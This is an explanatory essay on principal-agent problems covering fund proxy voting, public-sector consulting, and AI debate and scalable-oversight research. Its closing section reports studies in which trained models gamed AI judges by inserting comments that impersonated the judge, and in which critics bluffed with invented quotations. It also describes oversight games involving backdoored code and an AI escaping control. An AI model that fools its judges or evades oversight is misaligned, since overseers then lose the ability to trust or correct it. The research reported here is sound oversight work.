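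The funds have some influence even on settlements they never see. Company managers concede board seats because they fear how shareholders would vote, and Brav, Jiang and Li report that index funds' attitudes are especially important to which companies activists pursue and whether they settle. *Shareholder Monitoring through Voting* (2024) finds that index funds are 10 percentage points less likely than actively managed funds to vote for an activist's candidates. The difference is much smaller when the comparison includes settled contests and leaves out the three largest fund managers.

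### Engine No. 1 and Exxon

The most famous recent proxy fight did go to a vote. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund in San Francisco, called on ExxonMobil to change its board. The fund owned about 0.02% of the company, a stake worth roughly $40 million. It argued that Exxon had earned poor returns for years, had no convincing plan for a world that used less oil, and had no independent directors who had run a successful energy business. It proposed four candidates with experience in oil refining, renewable energy and energy policy.

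Exxon opposed all four of Engine No. 1's candidates. Large public pension funds in California and New York backed Engine No. 1, but they owned too few shares to win. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about a fifth of the shares. At the meeting on 26 May 2021, BlackRock voted for three of the four candidates, and the other two managers each voted for two. Three of the candidates won seats on the 12-member board.

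This was close to the process that Gilson and Gordon describe. The three managers were unlikely to start such a campaign themselves, but they could judge one. They didn't need to know how to run an oil company to see that too few of its directors did. They also chose among the candidates instead of accepting the whole group. Most of the savers whose shares they voted had no part in the decision and probably never heard how their fund voted.

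Shareholders got new directors, but Exxon did not change very much. It promised to cut emissions from its own operations and spent more on capturing carbon, but it kept its chief executive and in 2023 agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Its profits and share price recovered strongly, mostly because oil and gas prices rose, so it is hard to say how much the new directors contributed.

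In June 2021 Engine No. 1 launched an index fund, with the ticker symbol VOTE, meant to use its votes to press for change at large companies, but it sold its index fund business to the investment firm TCW in 2023. In January 2025 it announced a venture with Chevron, one of Exxon's main competitors, and the equipment maker GE Vernova to build gas-fired power stations for data centres. Shareholders who had supported Engine No. 1 mainly because of the climate might have been disappointed, but they did not depend on it, because the directors it had proposed owed their seats to the shareholders as a whole, who could vote them out at any later annual meeting.

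### Who decides how a fund votes

A large fund manager has to vote at thousands of meetings a year, most of them within a few months. For decades, many managers have bought advice from proxy advisers, firms that study each company's proposals and recommend how to vote. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis had about 97% of the market in 2024, according to Banking Dive. Each adviser is another agent in the chain, and a mistake or bias in its recommendations can affect many funds at once. Advisers probably have less influence in proxy fights, where the people who manage a fund's investments tend to make the decision themselves, as Gilson and Gordon note.

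In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase's asset-management arm told clients that it would stop using outside proxy advisers for its votes at American companies. Instead, an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ would gather and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Lipton's firm, say in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that it also makes recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers, as the advisers used to do. They expect more investors to build such systems.

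With Proxy IQ, a saver whose money JPMorgan manages has no more say than before, and now relies on the bank for the advice as well as the vote. This may be an improvement if the bank knows its clients' interests better than ISS does, but it also removes an outside opinion. Banks often want business from the companies whose shares they vote, and Brav and colleagues list this conflict of interest among the reasons ordinary fund managers make weak supervisors. An adviser that belongs to the bank is less likely to resist that pressure. If many managers build their own systems, their votes will no longer depend on the same two firms, though systems built on similar AI models and data could still make the same mistakes.

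American officials have also been trying to reduce the two firms' influence. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he accused them of advancing "radical politically-motivated agendas" and told the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider revising or rescinding the rule that governs proxy voting. Several Republican state officials were already investigating them. Glass Lewis plans to stop publishing its voting guidelines from 2027. A fund manager that can no longer adopt a standard set of recommendations has to compare several sources or form its own view, which gives the manager more responsibility for the vote but gives savers no more say in it.

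Some funds have begun to let savers choose how their shares are voted. BlackRock opened a programme for institutional clients in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street did the same for individual investors in 2023. A saver typically picks from a short list of voting policies. One follows the recommendations of each company's board, another gives more weight to environmental and social concerns, and a third leaves the decision to the fund manager. This is the only recent change that gives the owner of the money a decision an agent used to make.

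Choosing a policy is a limited decision. It does not let a saver choose between two candidates for Exxon's board, and outside advisers such as Glass Lewis write some of the policies on the list. But many savers can make this decision because it requires an opinion about what companies should aim for, not knowledge of refining or accounts, which few have. They can also change policy later without selling the fund.

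Gilson and Gordon doubted in 2013 that giving votes to savers would work, because they expected small, scattered owners to ignore their votes, as the shareholders described by Berle and Means did. Early results support their view. In 2025 Vanguard offered nearly four million investors a say in how their funds voted, and only about 2% used it.

If many more savers gave standing instructions on how to vote their shares, activists might find it harder to win. Engine No. 1 needed to persuade a few large fund managers, who had the staff to study its case. A good argument about one company could not change votes cast under thousands of savers' standing instructions, and the votes of savers who had chosen to follow the board would automatically go to the company's managers.

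## Governments that hire consultants to reduce their dependence on contractors

When a government hires consultants to help it rely less on other outside firms, the government is the principal, the contractor that runs its computers or repairs its roads is the agent, and the consultant is the counter-agent. A consulting firm earns more the longer a client keeps it, unlike an activist investor, which makes its money by selling its shares and leaving.

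### The smart-buyer problem

Suppose a city employs twenty engineers to maintain its traffic lights, then pays a company to do it instead. Most of the engineers join the company or retire. The few who stay can still tell whether a repair should have taken two hours or ten, because they have done the work themselves. Once they leave too, nobody at the city can write a precise specification for the next contract or recognise an inflated bill. If the city later wants the work back, it will have nobody who can judge which engineers to hire.

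In *Sharing Power* (1994), Kettl argued that American governments had mostly been poor judges of what they bought, partly because they rarely buy in truly competitive markets, and that they needed to become "smart buyers". In *Contracting Fairness* (2016), his testimony to Congress, he explained that this involves specifying clearly what the government wants, choosing good suppliers, and checking what they deliver. These tasks require skilled employees, and the White House budget office had named buying staff as one of the government's most critical skill gaps. Kettl also found that poor contract management was a problem in half of the 32 areas of government that federal auditors considered most prone to waste and fraud.

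It is less clear how much a smart buyer has to know. Kelman, who ran federal procurement policy in the 1990s, argues that a buyer need not know how to produce what it buys, because managing contracts is a different skill from making computers or running schools. On this view, the city could do without engineers if it kept a few good contract managers. Those managers could count how many traffic lights work, but they would need some knowledge of engineering, or help from someone who had it, to judge whether the company really needed to rewire a junction.

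The US Office of Personnel Management, which used to run most background checks for security clearances, lost control of a contractor it had created. In 1996 it turned its own investigations branch into a private company, US Investigative Services, and hired it to do the same work. Part of the company's pay depended on how many clearances it approved, according to Kettl, and investigators later found that it had long been certifying unfinished checks as complete. The company also had a contract to help the agency review completed cases, so some of its employees were checking their own colleagues' work. In 2014 the agency gave the final review back to federal staff, and later that year it stopped using the company. The agency found it much easier to take back the review than to replace the company's investigators, whose loss was one reason the backlog grew to more than 700,000 cases by 2018.

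### Whether consultants weaken the governments that hire them

Mazzucato and Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that consultants make governments more dependent on contractors. In their account, big firms sell an impression of expertise to governments that have already lost much of their own, and each contract leaves the government with less chance to learn. The firms underprice early projects to gain a foothold, then build close ties with the officials who award later ones.

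The industry rejects this. Isacsson (2023), who heads the British consultants' trade association, replies in *MCA CEO Tamzen Isacsson responds to claims of 'The Big Con'* that governments cannot sensibly employ every specialist they might need for a short project. She cites the consultants who helped deliver Britain's Covid vaccines on time. She also says contracts oblige firms to pass on their skills to civil servants. Such a clause is useful only if the civil servants can do the work afterwards, and she gives no figures on how often they can.

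Morris's *Review* of the book (2023) is more sympathetic. Morris, an emeritus professor at Oxford who has studied professional firms, finds the confidence trick plausible because consulting is complex and intangible, and inexperienced clients cannot judge its value. But he calls the book deliberately polemical and says its evidence was selected to fit the argument. He would have liked some cases in which consultants left a government more capable.

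*Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) tested part of the argument on 125 English public hospitals over six years. Average spending on consultants almost trebled in that time, but the researchers found no sign that this spending led hospitals to employ fewer managers. Hospitals with more managers for their size bought more advice.

Hospitals tended to spend less on outside advice when a larger share of their managers worked as internal consultants, planning and redesigning services that other people run. In one of the researchers' models, a hospital where these made up 20% of managers would spend about a fifth less than one where they made up 15%. This supports restoring competence as a way to reduce dependence. It is weaker evidence against Mazzucato and Collington, because a hospital's managers can all stay in their jobs and still lose the ability to do what consultants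 do for them.

### The KPMG contract in Canada

In its March 2023 budget, the Canadian government promised to spend less on consultants. An opposition MP, Gord Johns, later asked whether any department had hired outside firms to help find the savings, as the Western Standard reported. Natural Resources Canada disclosed that it had paid the consulting firm KPMG C$669,650, and no other department reported such a contract. According to Consulting.ca's *Federal government defends hiring KPMG for cost savings advice* (2023), the first C$325,000 bought three reports on cutting costs in areas that included IT contracting, cloud computing and software. The other C$344,650 was for a second task whose results the department listed as still to be determined.

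Critics said the contract paid consultants for advice on using fewer consultants. In a committee hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, an MP complained that ministers "have to rely on consultants to determine how to eliminate external consultants".

In a written answer, also on openparliament.ca, the minister put the contract at C$630,000 before tax and called it an independent financial review of spending on internal services. KPMG had looked at printers, vehicles and office space as well as the use of IT contractors. The minister also said the work began before the savings drive, and KPMG did win the contract on 13 July 2022, eight months before the budget. The critics had exaggerated, but they had some basis. KPMG did advise on the use of contractors, and the department itself had listed the contract when Johns asked about the savings drive.

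The department said that its own analysis and KPMG's work had led to proposals that might save C$5 million, starting in 2026. That would be more than seven times the fee. The department did not say how much of the savings its own staff had found, or how much would come from using fewer contractors.

KPMG's job was a fairly safe one to give a counter-agent. It compared the department with similar organisations, supplied reports and methods, and left the decisions to officials who were also doing their own analysis. KPMG had its own interests, since it also sells IT consulting to governments. But a department can ignore a biased report more easily than it can ignore a firm that runs its computers.

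But small advisory jobs can grow. The Auditor General of Canada's *Professional Services Contracts* (2024) covers 97 contracts, worth C$208.7 million, that 20 federal bodies awarded to another consulting firm, McKinsey, between 2011 and early 2023. The auditors found that 71% of the contracts had involved no competition. In a sample of 33, the files for 15 did not properly explain why the government needed the contract, and for 30, officials had not estimated the cost in enough detail beforehand. The auditors did not examine KPMG's work.

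Several contracts each led to a chain of others. National Defence gave McKinsey a C$22,000 contract, which was small enough to need no competition. Three more followed without competition, for a total of C$5 million. Another department's chain started at C$35,000 and reached C$5.8 million. Two state-owned corporations argued that switching firms would cost more because McKinsey already knew their business. The auditors checked two contracts justified this way, and only one had a figure for the saving.

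McKinsey received only 0.27% of what departments spent on such services, so its contracts may not be typical. But the argument for rehiring it could apply to any adviser. A consultant becomes more expensive to replace as it learns more about a client, even if the client has learned nothing.

### What the hospital studies can and cannot settle

*The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2019) compared consulting fees with efficiency over four years at almost all of England's acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals. Trusts that spent more on consultants were slightly less efficient, with about £880 in extra costs for every £100,000 of fees. For the average trust, that comes to around £10,600 a year on top of £1.2 million in fees.

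CMA Australia's *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good* republished an article by two of the researchers, and Isacsson objected that hospitals in trouble may simply need more advice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had tried to rule this out. They adjusted for each trust's efficiency in the previous year and found that high spending on consultants in one year went with inefficiency in the next. They found no statistically significant evidence that inefficient trusts went on to spend more.

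These checks help, but managers can often anticipate problems. A trust that expects a difficult reorganisation may hire consultants this year and see its costs rise next year, whatever the consultants do. The data would look the same if the consultants had caused the rise. Total spending also combines good and bad projects of very different kinds, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues accept that their tests do not prove causation. Convincing evidence would require hospitals to be assigned consultants in a way that was close to random.

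The same group's later work addresses dependence more directly. *The management consultancy effect* (2021) links the use of consultants to rising demand for them and to lower efficiency. According to PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, past spending strongly predicted later spending even where performance had not improved, and outsourcing had worse effects on efficiency when consultants advised hospitals on it. A hospital with lasting problems might have good reasons to keep hiring consultants, so the repeated spending could also have an innocent explanation.

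In *Changes in Nonprofit Hospitals' Finances, Operations, and Quality of Care*, Bruch, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of the difficulty by starting with each hospital's first contract. They compared 306 American hospitals that hired management consultants for the first time with 513 similar hospitals that did not. They found little evidence of improvement in finances, staffing or patients' health, and the only clear change was a small rise in readmissions after strokes. In UChicago Medicine's *Nonprofit hospitals spend billions on management consultants with no clear effect*, Bruch suggests that hospitals may get neither the large savings that consultants advertise nor the damage that critics expect. The hospitals chose whether to hire consultants, so unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

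### Two programmes that brought work back

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regained control of a large computer project with outside help. In 1998 it hired Computer Sciences Corporation to modernise its systems and manage the other suppliers. It also hired the non-profit MITRE as an independent adviser, and Congress let it recruit up to 40 experts at far above normal civil-service pay. The project fell years behind, and in 2005 the IRS began to take over the management itself. By 2012 it could update taxpayers' accounts daily instead of weekly, and the following year federal auditors removed the project from their high-risk list. Kettl credits the recovery to expert contractors whom the agency's own senior technologists managed carefully.

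The Pentagon relied on permanent staff instead of consultants. In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced that the department would replace thousands of contractors with civil servants, and it created nearly 17,000 posts to do so in the 2010 financial year. In August 2010 Gates said the savings had been disappointing, and he stopped creating such posts in his own office and the defence agencies.

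The Pentagon moved much faster than the IRS, and its new posts were permanent. The IRS project took well over a decade and cost more than $2 billion in its first ten years. Its highly paid experts served for limited terms, and many left after Congress let the special pay scheme lapse in 2013. MITRE was still advising the agency more than twenty years after it started.

It is hard to credit either programme with reducing outside spending. The IRS kept using contractors for much of the technical work. At the Pentagon, Gates admitted he could not find out how many contractors worked for his own office. Federal spending on contracts did fall by 18.6% between 2011 and 2015, but Kettl attributes this to budget caps and uncertainty about future funding. The two programmes also differed too much in size and purpose to show which route works better. The IRS did gain the ability to manage its suppliers,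 which a government may need more than lower spending.

In-house experts are also easy to abolish or overlook. The British government opened its own consulting unit in 2021 and closed it less than two years later. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* reports that many internal consulting teams survive in England's health service, but that managers often buy outside advice because they do not know the teams exist. The university's researchers are helping the teams form a network.

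### Contract terms that let a government leave

Mazzucato and Collington want governments to write learning and evaluation into contracts. A case the Canadian auditors found suggests that a promise of training is not enough. McKinsey was supposed to train federal employees to take over certain tasks, but the department amended the contract so that McKinsey did those tasks too. The auditors found too little justification for the change. A stronger contract would hold back part of the fee until the employees had done the work without help.

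The government must also own the data, software and technical documents that a successor would need. The US armed forces want to do more of the maintenance on their F-35 fighter jets themselves, but they depend on the manufacturers partly because they did not secure all the necessary technical data when they bought the aircraft. Buying the data later is difficult because the seller knows the government can't get it elsewhere.

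A fixed end date is useful if someone is ready to take over then. Otherwise officials have to choose between extending the contract and interrupting the service. Export Development Canada, one of the corporations in the McKinsey audit, awarded follow-on contracts partly to finish work that the first contract had required.

It also helps to bar the adviser from profiting when the contractor's work expands. As the operator of a federally funded research centre, MITRE may not compete with ordinary companies for the work it advises on. New York City had no effective protection of this kind when it hired a consultant to oversee CityTime, a computer system for recording employees' hours. The consultant took kickbacks from a subcontractor, and the cost rose from a planned $63 million to about $700 million. The main contractor paid about $500 million in 2012 to settle the criminal case against it,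 and a jury convicted the consultant in 2013. The city had hired him because he understood the project better than its own officials did, and their lack of knowledge also made it easy for him to deceive them.

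## Experiments in which AI systems argue before weaker judges

New York's officials had no good way to check what their consultant told them about CityTime. Researchers can put a judge in the same position, using questions to which the researchers know the answers, and count how often she decides correctly. In recent years they have run many such experiments with AI systems as the experts.

### How the experiments work

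In a typical experiment, researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two copies of a strong AI model. The copies argue for a few rounds, then a weaker judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. A judge who guesses at random will be right half the time.

Researchers test whether the second model helps by comparing debate with a baseline called "consultancy", in which a single model, the adviser, argues for one answer and the judge can often question it. Usually the adviser has to defend the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In an "open" version, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. A judge who always believes it is then right as often as the adviser is, and that score can be hard to beat.

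Early studies made the judge weaker by withholding information from her. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that the judge had not read the short story under debate, which ran 5,000 to 8,000 words, while the debaters had read it and could show her verified quotations. In 2023 and 2024, debates of this kind helped judges more than a single adviser did, partly because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the adviser often obscured the relevant evidence. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the gains were weak or absent.

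The second situation is closer to Arrow's hidden-knowledge problem, in which the principal can see the work but cannot tell whether it is right. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern judges in this position.

### People who read a debate

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported an experiment with 507 people in five conditions. They wrote 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and nuclear fusion. Each question offered a true statement and a false one. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false alternative was that the government had paid for early research and then decided such flights were not viable.

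Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate, then picked and rated again. The rules forbade looking anything up.

| What participants saw | People | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
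| A debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| A single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

Of the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. With the single adviser, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched to the wrong one. The adviser also raised people's confidence the most, although it did not make them more accurate overall.

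The main comparison is less decisive than it looks. The debate group happened to start 10 percentage points lower than the single-adviser group, which gave it more room to improve. It finished about 9 points ahead, but groups of this size could easily differ by that much by chance. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant.

The second condition tested whether people had learned something about the wider topic. Someone who accepts that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on a question about the crash of one in 2000. Accuracy was higher on the new question, but not significantly. Carro and colleagues think the benefit carried over, because this group ended up about as accurate as the main one. But their estimate of the difference between the two groups ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show whether it did.

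Carro and colleagues found that debate helped most when people began with a mistaken view of the whole topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so more than half were still wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had tested people with stronger prior beliefs on claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues saw larger gains, but their participants also started from lower accuracy.

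Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. Of everyone who had judged a debate on the question they were asked, either alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were correct, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. A principal could therefore act on the confident verdicts and get more help with the rest. She would need that help often, since only 27.6% of the verdicts had a confidence of 85 or more, and a quarter of those were wrong.

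### Several judges

Carro and colleagues got their best human result by combining votes. They sorted people who had separately read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and gave more weight to the votes of the more confident. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. When votes counted equally, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

The figures are a reanalysis of answers that people gave individually, before any discussion, and nobody voted as part of a group. They are close to what a simple calculation gives. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 65% of the time. In one of the experiments that supplied these answers, people then discussed the debate in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

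Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight AI models. Without special instructions, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges probably knew the relevant facts from training and had little to learn from a debate. When the researchers told half the judges to hold a mistaken view of the topic, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 and 10 points across all their verdicts, but the other three large models did not change significantly.

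AI judges on panels tended to conform. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while a judge who was wrong and outnumbered switched to the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five models, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion made the panels more accurate. The judges in the mixed panels were also told to adopt varied personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the instructions were responsible. Adding judges didn't reliably help.

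### People who expect the model to be right

People usually delegate to AI because it is right more often than they are, which makes it harder to distrust than an adviser that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an OpenAI chatbot, whose first answers were right 75% of the time. The conversations raised people's accuracy from somewhat over half to 71%, which was less than they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's first answer.

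Half of the participants first read arguments from the model for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn each. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, where a principal most needs help. In about 40 cases, people overcame a wrong answer by getting the chatbot to contradict itself or by piecing together what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would fail against a model that deceived competently or was consistently mistaken.

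The second experiment gave people far more time. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

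Both results look worse than those of an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that much of the benefit came from people answering what they already knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it becomes less useful as models improve. It also gives a principal no way to notice when the model is wrong about something she has never studied.

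### A critic that is free to agree

When researchers assign the answers, one debater usually has to defend a false one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did not assign answers. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and chooses whether to argue that it is right or wrong. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem and solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer explains and defends its solution with no critic present.

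The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right and wrong solutions. If 61% of the solutions are right and a judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 61%, but its macro-F1 is only about 38% because it catches none of the wrong ones.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself, without and with a critic |
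|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, by roughly 7 to 16 points. The low end is the Qwen result in the third row, which fell to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the benefit came from catching errors. In those three pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before.

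Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why the critic helped in some pairings but not others. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less themselves once a critic was present, and tended to summarise what it had said. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show how much each matters on its own.

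A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. When the two sides went on to argue, 94% to 99% of verdicts in the successful pairings stayed the same, and the scores did not improve. On the programming tasks, two independent advisers, each defending its own solution, helped the judge no more than one did, so a second advocate was no substitute for a critic.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems in a June 2026 update and found gains in five of eight pairings. Ordinary accuracy also rose in those five, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. One reader objected that a critic free to agree is not really an adversary, and that the method is more like a better-organised way of grading. The objection is fair if the aim is to test rivalry, but for a principal who wants a counter-agent, a critic that can agree may be more useful than one that must always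 object.

In the update, the larger Qwen critic's judge reached the correct verdict in about 88% of cases when the critic was right about a program, but in only 47% when the critic was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fell on harder problems, which may explain part of the gap. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's view without checking it, even when they appear to check. If so, the critic effectively decides the verdict instead of the proposer, which is still an improvement when the critic is more reliable. But the critic and the judge came from the same family of models in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors.

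### When models learn to win

None of these experiments trained the models to persuade their judges. A company that used debate to train its models would repeatedly reward them for winning, which would give them many chances to discover what fools the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training models to win debates made their judges more accurate.

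Google DeepMind's August 2026 study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used harder problems and stronger models. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts are the reward for training another.) A Gemini 2.5 Flash model was trained on competition mathematics problems, and a smaller Gemini model, whose weights stayed fixed, judged its solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour was the reward. The researchers withheld the correct answers from training and used them to check when the judge was being fooled.

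Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, which researchers call reward hacking. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and its reward as critic was the share of votes that the solution lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained a model directly on the correct answers. The 2-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas it had fallen steeply without the critic. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key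 cannot tell when the peak has passed.

Training did not make the critic honest. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it was rewarded only when the solution failed. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the contest even but left little room to explain a subtle mistake.

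The researchers also tried letting the solver reply to the critique, which brought no advantage with the standard judge. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest when the solver could reply, and final accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a single critique. Without the reply, the critic relied on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge.

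This result is compatible with Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique is enough. They measured single verdicts on the work of models that were not learning from the outcome. A reply seldom changes such a verdict, because an untrained critic has had no practice at bluffing. In training, the critic learns which bluffs work on the judge, and a reply gives the other side a chance to expose them. In both studies, ordinary judges gained nothing measurable from further turns, but the extra turn helped a judge too limited to work through the problem itself.

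The research group Arcadia Alignment found that the value of a reply also depends on the task. It imitated the pressure of training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, this selection lowered accuracy. Adding a critique removed the effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. On formal mathematical proofs, however, the reply made results worse. Selecting the most effective critiques rather than ordinary ones made almost no difference. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, so these differences between tasks are tentative.

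Theory offers only limited protection against bad incentives. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained agents to play prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still report misaligned incentives.

### Chains of overseers

If a weak judge can supervise a somewhat stronger model, that model might supervise a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, estimates how well such a chain would work. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and the system it oversees has a rating of $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

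$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A 400-point gap makes the odds 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger side, so the weaker side wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers gave each model a general rating based on how often users prefer its answers to other models' answers. They then had models play four games against each other and rated each model separately as an overseer and as the system being overseen. A 400-point gap in general ratings can therefore mean better or worse odds than 10 to 1 in a particular game, depending on how much general ability helps each side.

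| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five, identify the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice that a program contains hidden malicious behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

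Comparing debate directly with the other games is misleading, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas an overseer who acts at random almost never wins the others. Debate therefore looks several times safer, although at this gap its estimate is less than 2 percentage points better than guessing.

The trends as models improve are somewhat more encouraging. In debates on the study's main set of questions, better models were better judges, and their arguments were not noticeably harder to judge. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, but mainly because more of the stronger attackers' backdoors worked. Reviewers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it.

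The success rates in the table include the effect of using several steps of oversight where this improves the odds. In a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would succeed about 51% of the time. But smaller steps are easier, and in favourable conditions a chain raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95% in the researchers' model. When the supervised system has the advantage even against an overseer of equal general ability, a single step works best and the chance of success is low.

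These are estimates from lines fitted to the results of single games, and nobody ran the full chains. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although one flawed overseer could pass its faults on to the next. It assumes that each model can be fully trusted once it passes its check, which is generous given that the model was under suspicion until then. Strulovici's chain of monitors broke down because each monitor might take a bribe. Engels and colleagues add that a company would have to repeat the process as its models improved. If a chain worked 90% of the time and any failure were permanent, the company would have less than a 50% chance of still being in control after seven rounds.

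### How much the judge had to know

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a judge did not need to be able to solve a problem to evaluate solutions to it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight logic puzzles by itself, but with a critic's help it judged solutions well, with a macro-F1 of about 0.91. In contrast, gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming tasks, but its critic did not help it judge solutions to them. A good critic makes the judge's task easier, for example by pointing to an example grid that the proposed rule doesn't fit or an input that makes the program fail. The judge then has to check only that grid or input, but it must actually do the check.

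People in the study by Carro and colleagues needed even less technical knowledge. They read about 600 words of argument, and many changed their minds for the better. But 42% of them still chose the wrong answer, so a principal could hardly rely on one such judge for anything important. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people spent 20 minutes researching each question and still did no better than the model they were checking.

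Debate may be harmful when the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge is very large or very small. Carro and colleagues point out that in earlier work where nothing was hidden from AI judges, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was far weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Their own results with AI judges fit this pattern. Debate reduced the accuracy of the three small models and of Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too close to the debaters in ability. Human judges presumably had the widest gap and still benefited, but people differ from small AI models in many other ways, and Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap deliberately.

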